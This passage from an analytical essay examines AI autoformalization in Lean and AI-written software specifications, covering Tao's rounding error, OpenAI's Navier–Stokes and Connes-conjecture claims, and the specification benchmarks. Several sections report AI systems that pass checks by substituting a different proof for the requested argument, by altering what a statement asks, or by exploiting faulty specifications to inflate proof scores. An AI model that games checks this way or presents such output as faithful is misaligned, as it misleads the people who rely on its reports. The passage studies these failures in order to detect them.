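The outside review is the most informative because those mathematicians had not built the system. They examined one 49-page book, a little over 1% of the 26-book total. They judged most of the formalization solid and noticed that the AI had corrected mistakes in the original, including a theorem that was false as printed. But they rejected the last two results, which depended on claims that the AI had assumed without proof. The formalization's definition of an eigenvector, a vector that a matrix only stretches or shrinks, also allowed the zero vector, which mathematicians exclude because it would make every number an eigenvalue. The reviewers concluded that "the hardest statements are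 not formalized faithfully". The automated judges had also failed two of the book's 39 targets, and Rammal and colleagues take the broad agreement between the judges and the reviewers as a reason to trust the judges on the other books. One short book is weak evidence for that, especially as the system did better on it than on most of the others.

Feng and colleagues also turned their project into a test, in which a model receives a passage of the textbook and the earlier Lean definitions and must formalize what comes next. The best of 17 models scored 20.3%. A program strictly compares each definition with a human-approved version, so it may have rejected some faithful answers. Even so, the low score fits with how much the experts had to rewrite.

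Later theorems in the textbooks exposed the missing condition in logic and the errors in the Bender–Knuth rule. An AI could probably draft definitions for a hospital's drug-ordering system as quickly as for topology, but the hospital may have only a few theorems to test them with.

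## When the formal statement differs from the intended one

In January 2026, contributors to a Lean project on the prime number theorem needed a proof of an inequality. AlphaProof quickly produced a valid proof, but of the wrong inequality. Tao (2026) explains in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* that GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, had written the Lean statement from the informal one. He writes that he did not review it carefully enough because Lean accepted it and it looked right.

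The error was in the division. When Lean divides one natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) by another, the answer has to be a natural number too, so Lean rounds down. It therefore evaluates 3/2 as 1, and

n^(3/2) = n^1 = n.

The contributors wanted n^(3/2) to mean n times its square root. For n = 10,000, that is 1,000,000, but the Lean version gives 10,000. The inequality used this kind of division in several places. Lean even accepts the collapse as a theorem:

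```lean
example (n : ℕ) : n ^ (3 / 2) = n := by simp
```

Another contributor noticed the rounding and submitted a corrected statement. Tao approved it, which meant discarding AlphaProof's proof, and opened a new task for the intended inequality.

Tao calls this a minor speedbump and still thinks such tools save time overall. He says a person might have noticed that the lemma was suspiciously easy or oddly stated, whereas an AI tool may not. He expects somebody would eventually have found the error when they tried to use the lemma in the next step, and he argues that such errors get caught and fixed as long as the final theorems are stated correctly. But a safety specification is itself the final theorem, so no later step would expose a rounding error in it.

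AI had already done the search in this case, and the error arose in translation. The case tests validation, as do several larger cases from later in 2026.

### The Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean version

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million to anyone who settles whether the equations can break down for a fluid that starts out moving smoothly. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that about 10,000 AI agents had found such a breakdown after 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalize the proof in Lean and verify it. OpenAI published the Lean files, so anyone can rerun the check, as The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out.

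The check was important because people could hardly read the paper. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believed the 166-page manuscript was technically correct, but the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Quanta Magazine reports that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result.

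The Clay Institute had already chosen what to prove. Its official description contains four statements, A to D, and OpenAI says that its proof establishes C and D. Somebody still had to translate the statements into Lean. In a January discussion among Lean users (Vergo and Skrivan, 2026), Tomas Skrivan looked at an earlier Lean version of the problem, which he remembered as mostly AI-generated, and concluded that it was probably incorrect.

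Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared OpenAI's paper with its Lean files and found that the two contain different arguments. One of their examples is a lemma about undoing a derivative. Let F be a smooth function of two variables that repeats in both directions, like a wallpaper pattern, and whose average is zero. Let N be the operation that takes a function's derivative in one fixed direction. The lemma is about N⁻¹F, the zero-average function whose derivative in that direction is F, and it limits how large N⁻¹F can be. Write ‖G‖ᵣ for the largest size that G or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches. The two versions are then:

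Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

C and K are constants that may depend on m but not on F. The paper's version requires control of m + 4 derivatives of F. The Lean version requires m + 5, so it assumes more and is the weaker result. For a ripple that repeats 1,000 times across the pattern, each further derivative is about 6,300 (2π × 1,000) times larger. If C and K are similar, the Lean bound is looser by about that factor.

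The extra derivative comes from a small difference in method. Both proofs split F into waves of different frequencies. Undoing N can enlarge a wave in proportion to its frequency, which takes one derivative to offset. The waves must also shrink fast enough at high frequencies for their sum to be finite. In two dimensions, shrinking like the inverse cube of the frequency is enough. That takes three more derivatives, so the paper needs four. The Lean proof uses the inverse fourth power instead, so it needs five. F has derivatives of every order, so the stronger requirement doesn't obstruct the rest of the Lean proof.

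A deeper mismatch concerns a bound on the effect of pressure. The Lean version contains a quantity that the paper's does not, and the proofs also differ. The paper cites a published theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform. The Lean proof needs only an easier case of that theorem, which is a sensible choice because a Lean proof cannot rely on a citation. The Lean bound is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment in the period considered rather than at almost every moment, as in the paper.

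Bastounis and colleagues show that the Lean files do not certify the written proof, because the files contain a different one. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code reflects a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

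### How a faithful theorem can get an unfaithful proof

Bastounis and colleagues trace such mismatches to how an AI system formalizes a proof. The system starts with a Lean theorem and a written argument, and revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it. The loop doesn't reward the system for following the written argument, and if that argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

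They demonstrated this by giving GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof of a school algebra theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof claimed that the expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is false because at x = 0 the expression is 1 and the product is −1. When they asked for this argument in Lean, the model returned a valid proof that used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" could easily conclude that the original argument was sound.

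A substituted proof doesn't directly harm someone who relies on a verified system. The owner of the heating controller needs the theorem to be true and to mean the right thing, and any valid proof will do. The substitution becomes a problem when engineers use the written argument to learn why a system is safe, because nobody may have checked that argument.

The problem is more serious when the AI also writes the statements, because it can then also pass Lean's check by changing what it has to prove. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who examined the 26 textbook formalizations of Rammal and colleagues. Jack McCarthy looked at a book for which the project claimed to have formalized 56% of the target statements, and could not find one formalized statement without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that in the algebraic geometry book the system had proved exactly what was already in Mathlib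 and failed on everything else. These are informal comments on individual books, but they make it much harder to conclude that the other 25 books are as good as the one outside mathematicians reviewed favourably.

A paper may also claim more than has been formalized. In December 2026, OpenAI posted six manuscripts about spaces that have the topology of the four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), a public build indicates that Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, while the manuscripts make broader claims, including that there are infinitely many. One example is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, but "verified in Lean" applies only to that example and not to the broader claims.

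### Ten results and 218 definitions

*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) measures how much a human would have to read if only the statement needs a human reader. It covers ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science that OpenAI had published on 1 August with Lean proofs. Kallel is a strategy consultant and El Louadi works at a management school in Tunis, so neither is an authority on the mathematics, and they take no position on it. But their main evidence is file sizes and counts from a public repository, which anyone can recheck.

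OpenAI put the statements in separate files from the proofs, which is good engineering because it leaves people far less to read. The proofs come to 20.6 megabytes and the statements to 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. The longest statement file has fewer than 11,000 characters.

The statements are harder to read than their length suggests, because they contain 218 definitions written for the occasion, in support of 38 theorems:

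| Result | Local definitions |
|---|---|
| Spherical codes | 60 |
| Closest vector problem | 40 |
| Connes's rigidity conjecture | 22 |
| Multicolour Ramsey numbers | 3 |
| A non-sofic group | 3 |

The closest vector problem asks for the point of a regular grid nearest to a given point, and some modern cryptography depends on its difficulty. The statement about it includes OpenAI's own definitions of a Turing machine, of a verifier and of NP, a standard class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. The meaning of a claim that the problem is hard therefore depends on those definitions. Kallel and El Louadi don't count how many of the 218 concepts already had a definition in Mathlib, so some of the local definitions may have been unavoidable.

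The repository's metadata labels the release "agent-reviewed", meaning that AI agents reviewed it. As Kallel and El Louadi acknowledge, a person may also have read the statements, but OpenAI's record doesn't name anyone who did.

Kallel and El Louadi contrast this with OpenAI's disproof, from May, of Paul Erdős's conjecture about how often the same distance can occur among n points. On the day of the announcement, five mathematicians published a shorter version that they had checked themselves, and others soon built on it. Kallel and El Louadi think the difference is structural. Suppose that auditing one statement takes an expert 20 hours, and that the experts in a field can spare 200 hours a year. They can then audit 10 statements a year, however many AI produces. Checking a proof used to include some auditing of the statement, because anyone who followed the proof line by line had to understand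 what it was about. The kernel now makes that reading unnecessary.

The formula is right, but two cases from one company can't establish that nothing can reduce *a*, and AI may be able to do part of the reading. Bastounis and colleagues showed GPT-6 Astra the two Navier–Stokes lemmas and asked whether Lean's versions differed from the paper's. It identified the extra derivative in 3 minutes and 24 seconds and the altered pressure bound in 3 minutes and 8 seconds, with page and line numbers. The researchers describe their own manual checks as delicate and very time-consuming. They had told the model which lemmas to examine and that they suspected a mistranslation, so these results don't measure how many errors it would find unprompted. But an expert who starts with a list of suspected differences will probably finish sooner.

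### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

One of the ten results shows what can happen when no expert has publicly vouched for a statement. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. Mathematicians can build an object called a von Neumann algebra from any group, and quite different groups sometimes produce the same algebra. Around 1980, Alain Connes conjectured that this cannot happen for groups that meet two conditions. The first, the infinite conjugacy class condition, requires each element other than the identity to have infinitely many variants of a certain kind within the group. The second, property (T), is a form of rigidity. OpenAI's model constructed two different groups that, according to its 37,000 lines of Lean, meet both conditions and have the same algebra.

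J. L. Nielsen published a critique within a day, which the journalist 梦晨 (2026) reported as a refutation in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！*. Nielsen had traced the Lean code object by object and argued that one of the two groups meets neither condition. The article gives three possible explanations: the code might define property (T) unfaithfully, the proof might cover only part of the group, or the group in the code might not be the one in OpenAI's accompanying description.

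Only the first of these could rescue the conjecture. Kallel and El Louadi report that the formal statement explicitly requires the conjugacy class condition and defines it in the standard way. If a proof covered only part of the group, the kernel would have rejected it. If the description matched the wrong group, OpenAI would have to correct it, but the counterexample would stand, because any two groups of the required kind disprove the conjecture. So unless the kernel has a bug, the dispute depends on whether the 22 definitions mean what specialists think they mean. For example, the definition of property (T) covers only certain spaces, which depend on a technical setting in Lean, and an expert would have to confirm that this restriction is harmless.

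Nielsen wrote his two objections in Lean as well, and both compile without errors or gaps, according to the critique's abstract as quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026). A working kernel can't accept both that a group meets a condition and that it doesn't. The two sets of files must therefore concern different groups or use different definitions, and running Lean again won't show which ones match Connes's conjecture.

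According to Kallel and El Louadi, a mathematician at OpenAI publicly rebutted the critique, and commentators found an apparent error in its group theory. The institution Nielsen listed seemed to exist only as a website, and the critique's text appeared to be machine-generated. By then, at least three independent AI-generated counterexamples to the conjecture from different laboratories were circulating, which makes it somewhat more likely that the conjecture is false. Some participants asked language models which side was right. At the end of August, no specialist had read the 223-line statement and publicly said what it meant. In mid-September, theHigherGeometer was still relaying the critique's claim that the conjecture "remains open", and the dispute appears to be unresolved.

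Kallel and El Louadi estimate that the right reader could read those 223 lines in an afternoon but would need days to certify them. That reader would have to know von Neumann algebras, read Lean fluently and be willing to spend days on another organization's claim. Few people fit that description, and few will understand both a hospital's drug-ordering rules and formal logic.

### Why no proof can establish that a statement is faithful

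One old argument is that this part of the work can never be mechanized. In 1988, the philosopher James Fetzer argued that a formal proof can establish relations only between formal objects, and that no derivation can show whether a formal object corresponds to something outside the formal system. He was thinking of programs and the physical machines that run them. Kallel and El Louadi apply his argument to mathematical statements and what mathematicians mean by them.

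Kallel and El Louadi argue that checking whether a formal statement matches its intended meaning leads to a regress. Suppose that S is a formal statement meant to express an informal question Q. To check mechanically that S matches Q, we need a formal version of Q, S′, to compare it with. A prover may then show that S and S′ are equivalent, but we still have to check that S′ matches Q. We could add S″, but the process ends only when somebody judges, without a proof, that a formal statement means what was intended. Kallel and El Louadi conclude that a human has to make this judgement.

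The regress does rule out a kernel for faithfulness. In the earlier benchmarks, for example, every equivalence test relied on a reference translation that a person had accepted without proof. But the regress doesn't show that only a human can make the final judgement. A language model can also judge, without proof, that a Lean statement matches an English theorem, though like a person it may be wrong. In the audits by Zhang and colleagues, people confirmed about 96% of the matches that models had accepted. We need experiments to find out how cheap and reliable such judgements can become.

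Human judgement has let errors through in very careful work. Kallel and El Louadi describe a detail in Hales's work on the Kepler conjecture, which N. Scharf pointed out in 2017. Hales bounded the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r by

π/√18 + c/r,

where the constant c could depend on the packing. The intended statement had one constant for all packings. With a separate constant for each, the bound still approaches π/√18 for any given packing as the ball grows, but at any particular radius it gives no limit that applies to all packings at once. The two statements differ only in whether "there is a constant" comes before or after "for every packing".

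A person does have one advantage with safety requirements, because the intended meaning may not be public. A model can learn what a famous conjecture means from the literature, but the owner of a heating controller may be the only one who knows what she meant by "comfortable", and the model can only guess unless it asks her.

### Harder than the halting problem

Bastounis and colleagues prove a different limit. An AI system that always translates mathematical text faithfully, and always recognizes text that has no faithful translation, would have to solve problems even harder than the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for any computer program, whether it will eventually stop.

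Their example looks like a trivial exercise. A textbook author takes a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients, in the variables n, x₁, …, xₖ. The author then defines a number m as the smallest n for which p = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, xₖ, sets r = 1/(m + 1), and remarks that

(r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

If p is x₁ + x₂ + n − 3, solutions exist for n = 0, 1, 2 and 3 but not for n = 4. So m is 4, r is 1/5, and the remark is true. If p is x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has a solution, namely x₁ = n and x₂ = 0. Then m doesn't exist, r is undefined, and the remark has no faithful translation.

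Lean would accept a translation anyway. Mathlib's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 by convention if the set is empty. So the code gives m = 0 and r = 1, and Lean confirms that 2² = 1 + 2 + 1. A system that keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts one will stop at this misformalization.

To avoid this in every case, a translator would have to know whether m exists, and no algorithm can always tell. The proof uses a theorem of Davis, Putnam, Robinson and Matiyasevich that lets mathematicians encode computer programs as polynomials. For any program, there is a polynomial p in n and nine unknowns x₁, …, x₉ such that p = 0 has a solution for a given n exactly when the program stops on input n. So m exists exactly when the program runs forever on some input. Logicians already knew that no algorithm can decide this for every program, even with an oracle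 that answers every halting question. Bastounis and colleagues add further layers of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition of m to obtain a series of problems, each harder than the last, with no upper limit.

The theorem is about a system that must translate every possible text correctly, so it has little bearing on how much work a typical translation takes. Similarly, no algorithm can decide for every mathematical statement whether it has a proof, yet Aleph Prover solved all 672 problems in PutnamBench. The texts that make translation impossible in the worst case encode the behaviour of arbitrary programs in polynomials, and people who write safety requirements have no reason to write such texts.

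People can't solve these problems either. A mathematician given the exercise with an unfamiliar polynomial would have no general method for determining whether m exists. She would ask the author for a proof that it does, or write the remark as "if m exists, then …". A translation system can do both. Writing the assumption into the theorem makes it visible to a reader, as with the outside temperature in the heating example. Bastounis and colleagues say that a trustworthy translator will sometimes have to answer "I don't know".

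The ambiguity they study is also unusual, because whether m exists is a mathematical fact that is merely hard to discover. If a hospital rule requires a "prompt" review of a prescription, somebody has to decide, rather than discover, whether "prompt" means ten minutes or two hours. The theorem has no bearing on how long that decision takes. The more practical warning about default values does apply to safety specifications. The rounding of 3/2, the 0 for an empty set and the 0 for a division by zero are conventions that let a statement pass when part of it has lost its meaning.

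### Ways to check a statement

A natural safeguard is to have an AI translate the Lean statement back into ordinary language, so that someone who can't read Lean can compare it with the original. Bastounis and colleagues object that this translation may also be unfaithful. A model that missed the rounding in Tao's inequality when translating into Lean could easily miss it again when translating back, and the reader would see n^(3/2) in both texts. In their own audit, GPT-6 Astra restated the Lean bounds in the paper's notation and its versions agreed with the researchers' reading, which is some evidence for the method, though from a sample of only two. Using a different model to translate back would probably help, since two models are less likely to miss the same things, though they may have been trained on much of the same text.

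Testing a statement's consequences doesn't depend on anyone's reading of it. Evaluating the misformalized n^(3/2) at n = 4, for example, gives 4 instead of 8. In the textbook exercise, a cautious formalizer could try to prove in Lean that m has its defining property. The proof fails for the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, because m is 0 and the equation for n = 0 does have a solution, with x₁ and x₂ both 0. Tests like these take seconds to run, and AI could propose hundreds of them. The best evidence that this approach works comes from the textbook projects, where later theorems exposed several bad definitions. However, other errors in the same projects had no effect on any proof, and tests find errors only where a person has thought to test or a model has proposed a test.

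Another method is to have two teams formalize the same requirement independently and then ask a prover to show that their versions are equivalent. A slip such as the rounding of 3/2 would then go unnoticed only if both teams made it. The three AI-generated counterexamples to Connes's conjecture look like a good opportunity for this. The prover would have to compare the definitions, because any two proved theorems are equivalent in the trivial sense that Min and colleagues described. For instance, it would have to show that a group has property (T) under one laboratory's definition exactly when it has property (T) under another's. Even then, two teams that start from the same vague sentence may make the same wrong assumption, especially if both use the same model.

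Kallel and El Louadi advise using definitions from a shared library wherever they exist. Many people have read and built on those definitions, unlike the 218 local ones. The vetted one-line statement of the Riemann hypothesis is the best case for this approach. OpenAI's August release included the files for checking that each proof establishes its separate statement, but that check can't confirm, for example, that one of the statements expresses Connes's conjecture. Library definitions can also be misused. Tao's inequality went wrong through ordinary division, and the textbook exercise through Mathlib's function for smallest elements.

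Even with these methods, someone has to take responsibility for the statement. Kallel and El Louadi suggest making this a named and credited job, separate from refereeing the proof. They also suggest labeling claims with one of four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, only the kernel has checked the proof. At the second, the statements are in separate files for others to audit, and they place the August release here. At the third, a named expert has audited the statement, and at the highest, someone has also published the argument that it matches the informal claim. A regulator could use a similar label on a safety specification to see whether anyone who understood the hospital had read it.

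How much work it takes to validate a statement depends mostly on how many definitions it needs and how many of them people have already checked. This is encouraging for mathematics, where every later theorem about the zeta function can reuse the same definition of it. The first specification for a hospital will be more like the spherical codes file, with dozens of new terms and few people qualified to read them. If other hospitals adopt the same definitions, their specifications should take much less work to check, provided that their staff mean the same things by "dose", "patient" and "prompt".

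## Experiments on writing specifications for software

Software specifications are easier to test than most formal mathematics because anyone can run a program and look at its output. Anyone who knows the right output for an input can check whether a specification accepts it. Researchers have used such checks to measure how well AI turns descriptions of programs into specifications. Of the tasks measured so far, this is the closest to writing a safety specification, but it needs few new definitions and almost no modelling. The findings mainly concern translation and validation, and some also concern search.

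### Intent formalization

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) is named after the problem of turning what a user wants into specifications that a machine can check. Lahiri distinguishes this problem from autoformalization, which starts from a complete text. A request for software is usually incomplete, and only the user can say what they meant.

His example is the request "given a list of integers, remove duplicates." For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one user may expect [1, 2, 3, 4]. Another may want to remove every number that appears more than once, which leaves [1, 3, 4]. A typical language model writes code for the first reading without giving the user a chance to clarify.

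Lahiri gives a two-line specification for the second reading. Every number in the output must occur exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input must be in the output. This rules out [1, 2, 3, 4]. But even though an expert wrote the specification for a printed illustration, it also accepts [4, 4, 3, 1], which contains a duplicate, because neither condition limits repetition or order in the output.

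Users don't always need a full specification, and Lahiri describes a range of options. Tests take the least effort, and each one fixes the output for one input. Assertions come next, and a program checks them whenever it runs. Logical contracts in languages such as Dafny cover all inputs, but somebody has to prove that the program meets them. At the far end, specifications in small special-purpose languages are so complete that a tool can generate correct code from them.

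He cites evidence that AI can write useful assertions. On Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects, language models wrote postconditions (conditions that a function's output must meet) that caught one in eight of the bugs, including some that an established tool had missed. A specification can evidently be useful even if it misses most errors, though a safety case would need far more.

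### Marking a specification without reading it

Suppose a function should return the largest element of a list. The correct outputs are 7 for [3, 7, 2], 5 for [5], 4 for [4, 4] and −3 for [−3, −8]. We also make up two wrong outputs for each list: 3 and 8 for [3, 7, 2], 4 and 6 for [5], 3 and 5 for [4, 4], and −8 and 0 for [−3, −8]. A good specification accepts the four correct outputs and rejects the eight wrong ones.

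| Specification | Correct outputs rejected (of 4) | Wrong outputs accepted (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| No element is larger than the result | 0 | 4 |
| The result is in the list | 0 | 2 |
| The result is in the list and larger than every other element | 1 | 0 |
| The result is in the list and no element is larger | 0 | 0 |

A computer can produce these counts without anyone reading the specifications. A specification that accepts a wrong output is unsound, and one that rejects a correct output is incomplete. (Lahiri uses these two words the other way round.)

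The counts depend on which tests we choose. Without the list [4, 4], the third specification would look perfect. If we had made wrong outputs only by adding 1 to the correct ones, the second would look perfect, because 8, 6, 5 and −2 aren't in their lists. Lahiri therefore wants the wrong outputs to resemble mistakes that people and AI actually make. None of the four specifications handles the empty list sensibly. The first accepts any output for it and the others accept none, so somebody has to forbid that input or decide what the correct output is.

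Researchers have several ways to find realistic mistakes. One is to alter a correct program slightly, for instance by making it look for the smallest element instead of the largest, and check whether the specification rejects the altered version. *KBSpec* (2026) scores a specification by the fraction of altered programs it rejects, so rejecting 17 of 20 scores 85%. *SpecRL* (2026) has a language model propose plausible wrong outputs, such as values that are off by one.

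Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, used a better source, the programming-contest website Codeforces. After a competitor's program passes the official tests there, other competitors may "hack" it by finding an input on which it fails. These hacks supply wrong outputs from nearly correct programs, and they exposed faulty specifications that the official tests missed.

Agarwal and colleagues also test whether a specification describes the allowed inputs correctly. They illustrate this with a function that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0, and returns −1 if the number isn't there. In [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], the first 20 is at position 1. A specification can go wrong in four ways:

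- It requires each element to be strictly larger than the last, and so rejects this valid list.
- It forgets to require sorting, and so accepts [3, 2, 3].
- It doesn't allow −1, and so rejects the correct answer when the number sought is 24.
- It doesn't require the *first* position, and so accepts 3 as an answer for 20.

Some specifications contain phrases such as "for every position" that a computer can't normally run. Agarwal and colleagues extended Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, to turn most such specifications into ordinary code.

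Running a specification can reveal errors that experts overlook. Lahiri describes a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function returning the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and the result to contain no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but an automatic check found that it accepts the empty list whatever the inputs are. Changing "if" to "if and only if" in one line fixed this.

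Automatic marking also gives developers a score they can use to train models to write specifications, which they previously lacked. *SpecRL* rewards a model according to the share of wrong outputs its specification rejects. This could help specification writing improve as kernels helped proof search, though the reward is less trustworthy than a kernel's proof check. *SpecRL* also treats the existing program's behaviour as correct, so a specification that accurately describes a bug in the program will score well.

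### What the benchmarks measured

In 2025, AI models were worse at writing proofs than at writing code or specifications. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan et al., 2025) tested the three skills separately on 189 small programming tasks in Lean. OpenAI's o3, the best general model, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks and sound and complete specifications for 52.3%, but proved the target theorem for only 4.9%. The best result for proofs was 20.1%, after 64 rounds of correction with Lean's error messages.

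*CLEVER* (2025) set a stricter test. The model had to write a specification and prove it equivalent to a hidden reference specification. It then had to write a program and prove that the program met the reference. At first, no system completed all of these steps on more than one of the 161 tasks.

Most other benchmarks supply the specification. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, requires only code and proofs. *P³* (2026) lists eight benchmarks for verified code, of which only VERINA and CLEVER require specifications as well as code and proofs. *P³* also introduces a benchmark with tasks from real libraries on the code-sharing site GitHub, but it too supplies the specification.

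Researchers have since built benchmarks for specifications alone. *CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,494 self-contained functions and 500 issues from real Python projects. Its specifications are ordinary Python code, so models didn't have to know an unfamiliar language. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the 164 functions of HumanEval, a well-known set of programming exercises. Its specifications are in Rocq, a proof assistant long used in software verification. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, reran CLEVER with newer AI agents.

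| Test | Language | Tasks | How it marks specifications | Best score | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA, 2025 | Lean | 189 | Proofs and tests against a reference | 52.3% | o3 |
| CLEVER, 2025 | Lean | 161 | Proof of equivalence to a reference | 1.9% | Earlier models |
| CLEVER, rerun in 2026 | Lean | 161 | The same | 41.6%, over several runs | Claude Opus 4.6 agent |
| Chen and colleagues, functions | Python | 2,494 | Tests | 47.0% | GPT-5-mini |
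| Chen and colleagues, real projects | Python | 500 | Tests | 20.2% | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Verus | 581 | Tests, including hacks | 77.8% | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Yang and colleagues | Rocq | 164 | Proofs about individual test cases | 28.0% | Gemini 3 Pro Preview |

None of these tests includes the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Those models did far better than their predecessors at translating textbook theorems, so they would probably score higher on these tests too.

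The marking accounts for as much of the spread in the table as the models do. Yang and colleagues count a specification as accepting a correct output only if a language model can prove in Rocq that it does. When they gave the best prover their own expert-written specifications, it finished the proofs for all the correct outputs on only 50 of the 164 functions. Specifications written by the same model passed the full test on 46, or 28%. That score therefore mostly measures how well the model searches for proofs, even though the benchmark is meant to measure specifications.

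Agarwal and colleagues, whose tests mostly avoid this problem, found that specifications are often too permissive. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote specifications that accepted everything they should on 76.6% of the problems, but only 57.8% also rejected everything they should. Chen and colleagues found the same tendency on single functions, but on real projects the models' specifications more often rejected correct behaviour, partly because they described one particular implementation too closely. Many also failed because they referred to other parts of the project incorrectly.

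A model that writes a correct program can still get the specification wrong. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems that had a single right answer for each input and for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a faulty specification. The model had solved 153 of them in Python. On the real projects, Claude 4.5 Sonnet resolved about 77% of the issues but wrote adequate specifications for only about 21%. Part of the gap may arise because models were trained on enormous amounts of code and few specifications. But specifications were much harder to get right than code even when they were written in Python.

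Drafting specifications with a model was cheap. Agarwal and colleagues capped spending at $2.50 per problem, so one attempt at all 581 problems cost at most about $1,450. The best model would have produced about 452 specifications that passed the tests and 129 that failed. Without the tests, its user would have had no easy way to tell which were which. By comparison, experts took several person-weeks to write and review Yang and colleagues' 164 specifications, or about an hour per function, assuming four person-weeks.

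### Half of the reference specifications were wrong

When Sosso and colleagues reran CLEVER, the agents often reported, usually correctly, that a task was impossible because its reference specification was faulty. The audit found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 human-written reference specifications, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding.

Many of the errors were mistakes in writing Lean. In 15 tasks, the specification used "and" where it needed "if … then". For example, the rule "if the list is not empty, the result is in the list" might be written as "the list is not empty *and* the result is in the list". That version is false whenever the list is empty, so no program can satisfy it for all lists. In 21 of the faulty references, the author had misread the task. Claude's specifications had few of these Lean mistakes, but they sometimes left out a requirement.

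The audit also found that proof attempts exposed only about half of the faulty reference specifications in CLEVER. Earlier examples, such as the heating controller's missing assumption about outdoor temperature, suggest that attempting a proof is a good way to find gaps. But for most of the faulty specifications that went undetected in CLEVER, the agents wrote a program and proved that it met the specification. Claude did this for 34 tasks. A proof attempt tends to fail when a specification requires too much, but a specification that requires too little makes the proof easier.

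Comparing two specifications exposed far more of the errors. This comparison can also fail, because any two specifications that no program can satisfy are equivalent under CLEVER's test. Claude proved two such equivalences. Sosso and colleagues suggest requiring a working program that meets each specification, which would rule out these cases.

A reasonable specification could fail even when the reference was sound. Sosso and colleagues call a specification valid if it is a defensible reading of the description. On the 80 tasks with sound references, Claude's first two runs produced a valid specification for 77, but Claude could prove only 61 equivalent to the reference. The specifications and references differed most often on what should happen at the edge of the allowed inputs. For example, a description may not mention negative numbers, and two careful people may make different assumptions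 about them.

The researchers then asked Claude to write out all the admissible readings. It wrote 290 specifications for 105 tasks, many of which had faulty references, and matched the reference on 11 of the tasks. The total on the sound tasks rose only from 61 to 65, so writing more drafts did little to make up for not knowing what the author had meant.

### Whether proof has improved faster

CLEVER comes closest to a before-and-after comparison. In 2025, the best system certified specifications for 3 tasks and programs for 14. In the 2026 rerun, the best results were 67 specifications and 105 programs. The number of certified specifications grew by the larger factor, but from only 3. Certifying a specification requires an equivalence proof, so much of that gain may have come from better provers. The newer agents also had better tools, and the original systems had only ten minutes per task.

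When the references were sound, agents proved a program correct for up to 72 of 78 tasks (92.3%) and certified a specification for up to 65 of 80 (81.3%). In VERINA, a year earlier, the success rates were 4.9% for proof and 52.3% for specification. The tasks and scoring differ, so we can't calculate a rate of improvement, but proof was clearly the weaker skill and is now at least as strong. That fits Kleppmann's forecast that specifications would become the main difficulty once AI could write the proofs.

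When the agents proved programs against their own specifications instead of the references, however, Claude produced a valid specification, a program and a proof for 151 of the 157 feasible tasks. The agents themselves judged which specifications were valid, though the researchers inspected Claude's work and found its reasoning reliable. HumanEval, the source of the tasks, is also old and public, so models have probably seen the exercises. With those reservations, AI can now almost routinely turn a clear description of a short function into a verified program.

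Provers still perform poorly on larger programs. Tan reports weak preliminary results on a benchmark drawn from a real cryptography library. He also shows how faulty specifications can inflate proof scores. After he removed tasks with exploitable specifications, further training raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%, well below the earlier 58.1%. The two experiments used different tasks and training, so only part of the difference can be due to the exploits.

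### Checking without asking the user

A language model can judge specifications by reading them, but it misses many faulty ones. Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge 191 of its own specifications that had failed their tests, and it approved 49 of them (26%). A newer model, or one that hadn't written the specifications, might do better.

Another approach is to have the model write many specifications and take the most common one. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, explain how this can go wrong. In one HumanEval exercise, the function must return the last position at which a list decreases, or −1 if it never does. Of 30 specifications from one model, 5 were correct, but 8 made the same mistake of always allowing −1, so the most common specification was wrong. A faulty program that returns −1 for [6, 0, 1, 2, 3],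 where the right answer is 1, would satisfy it.

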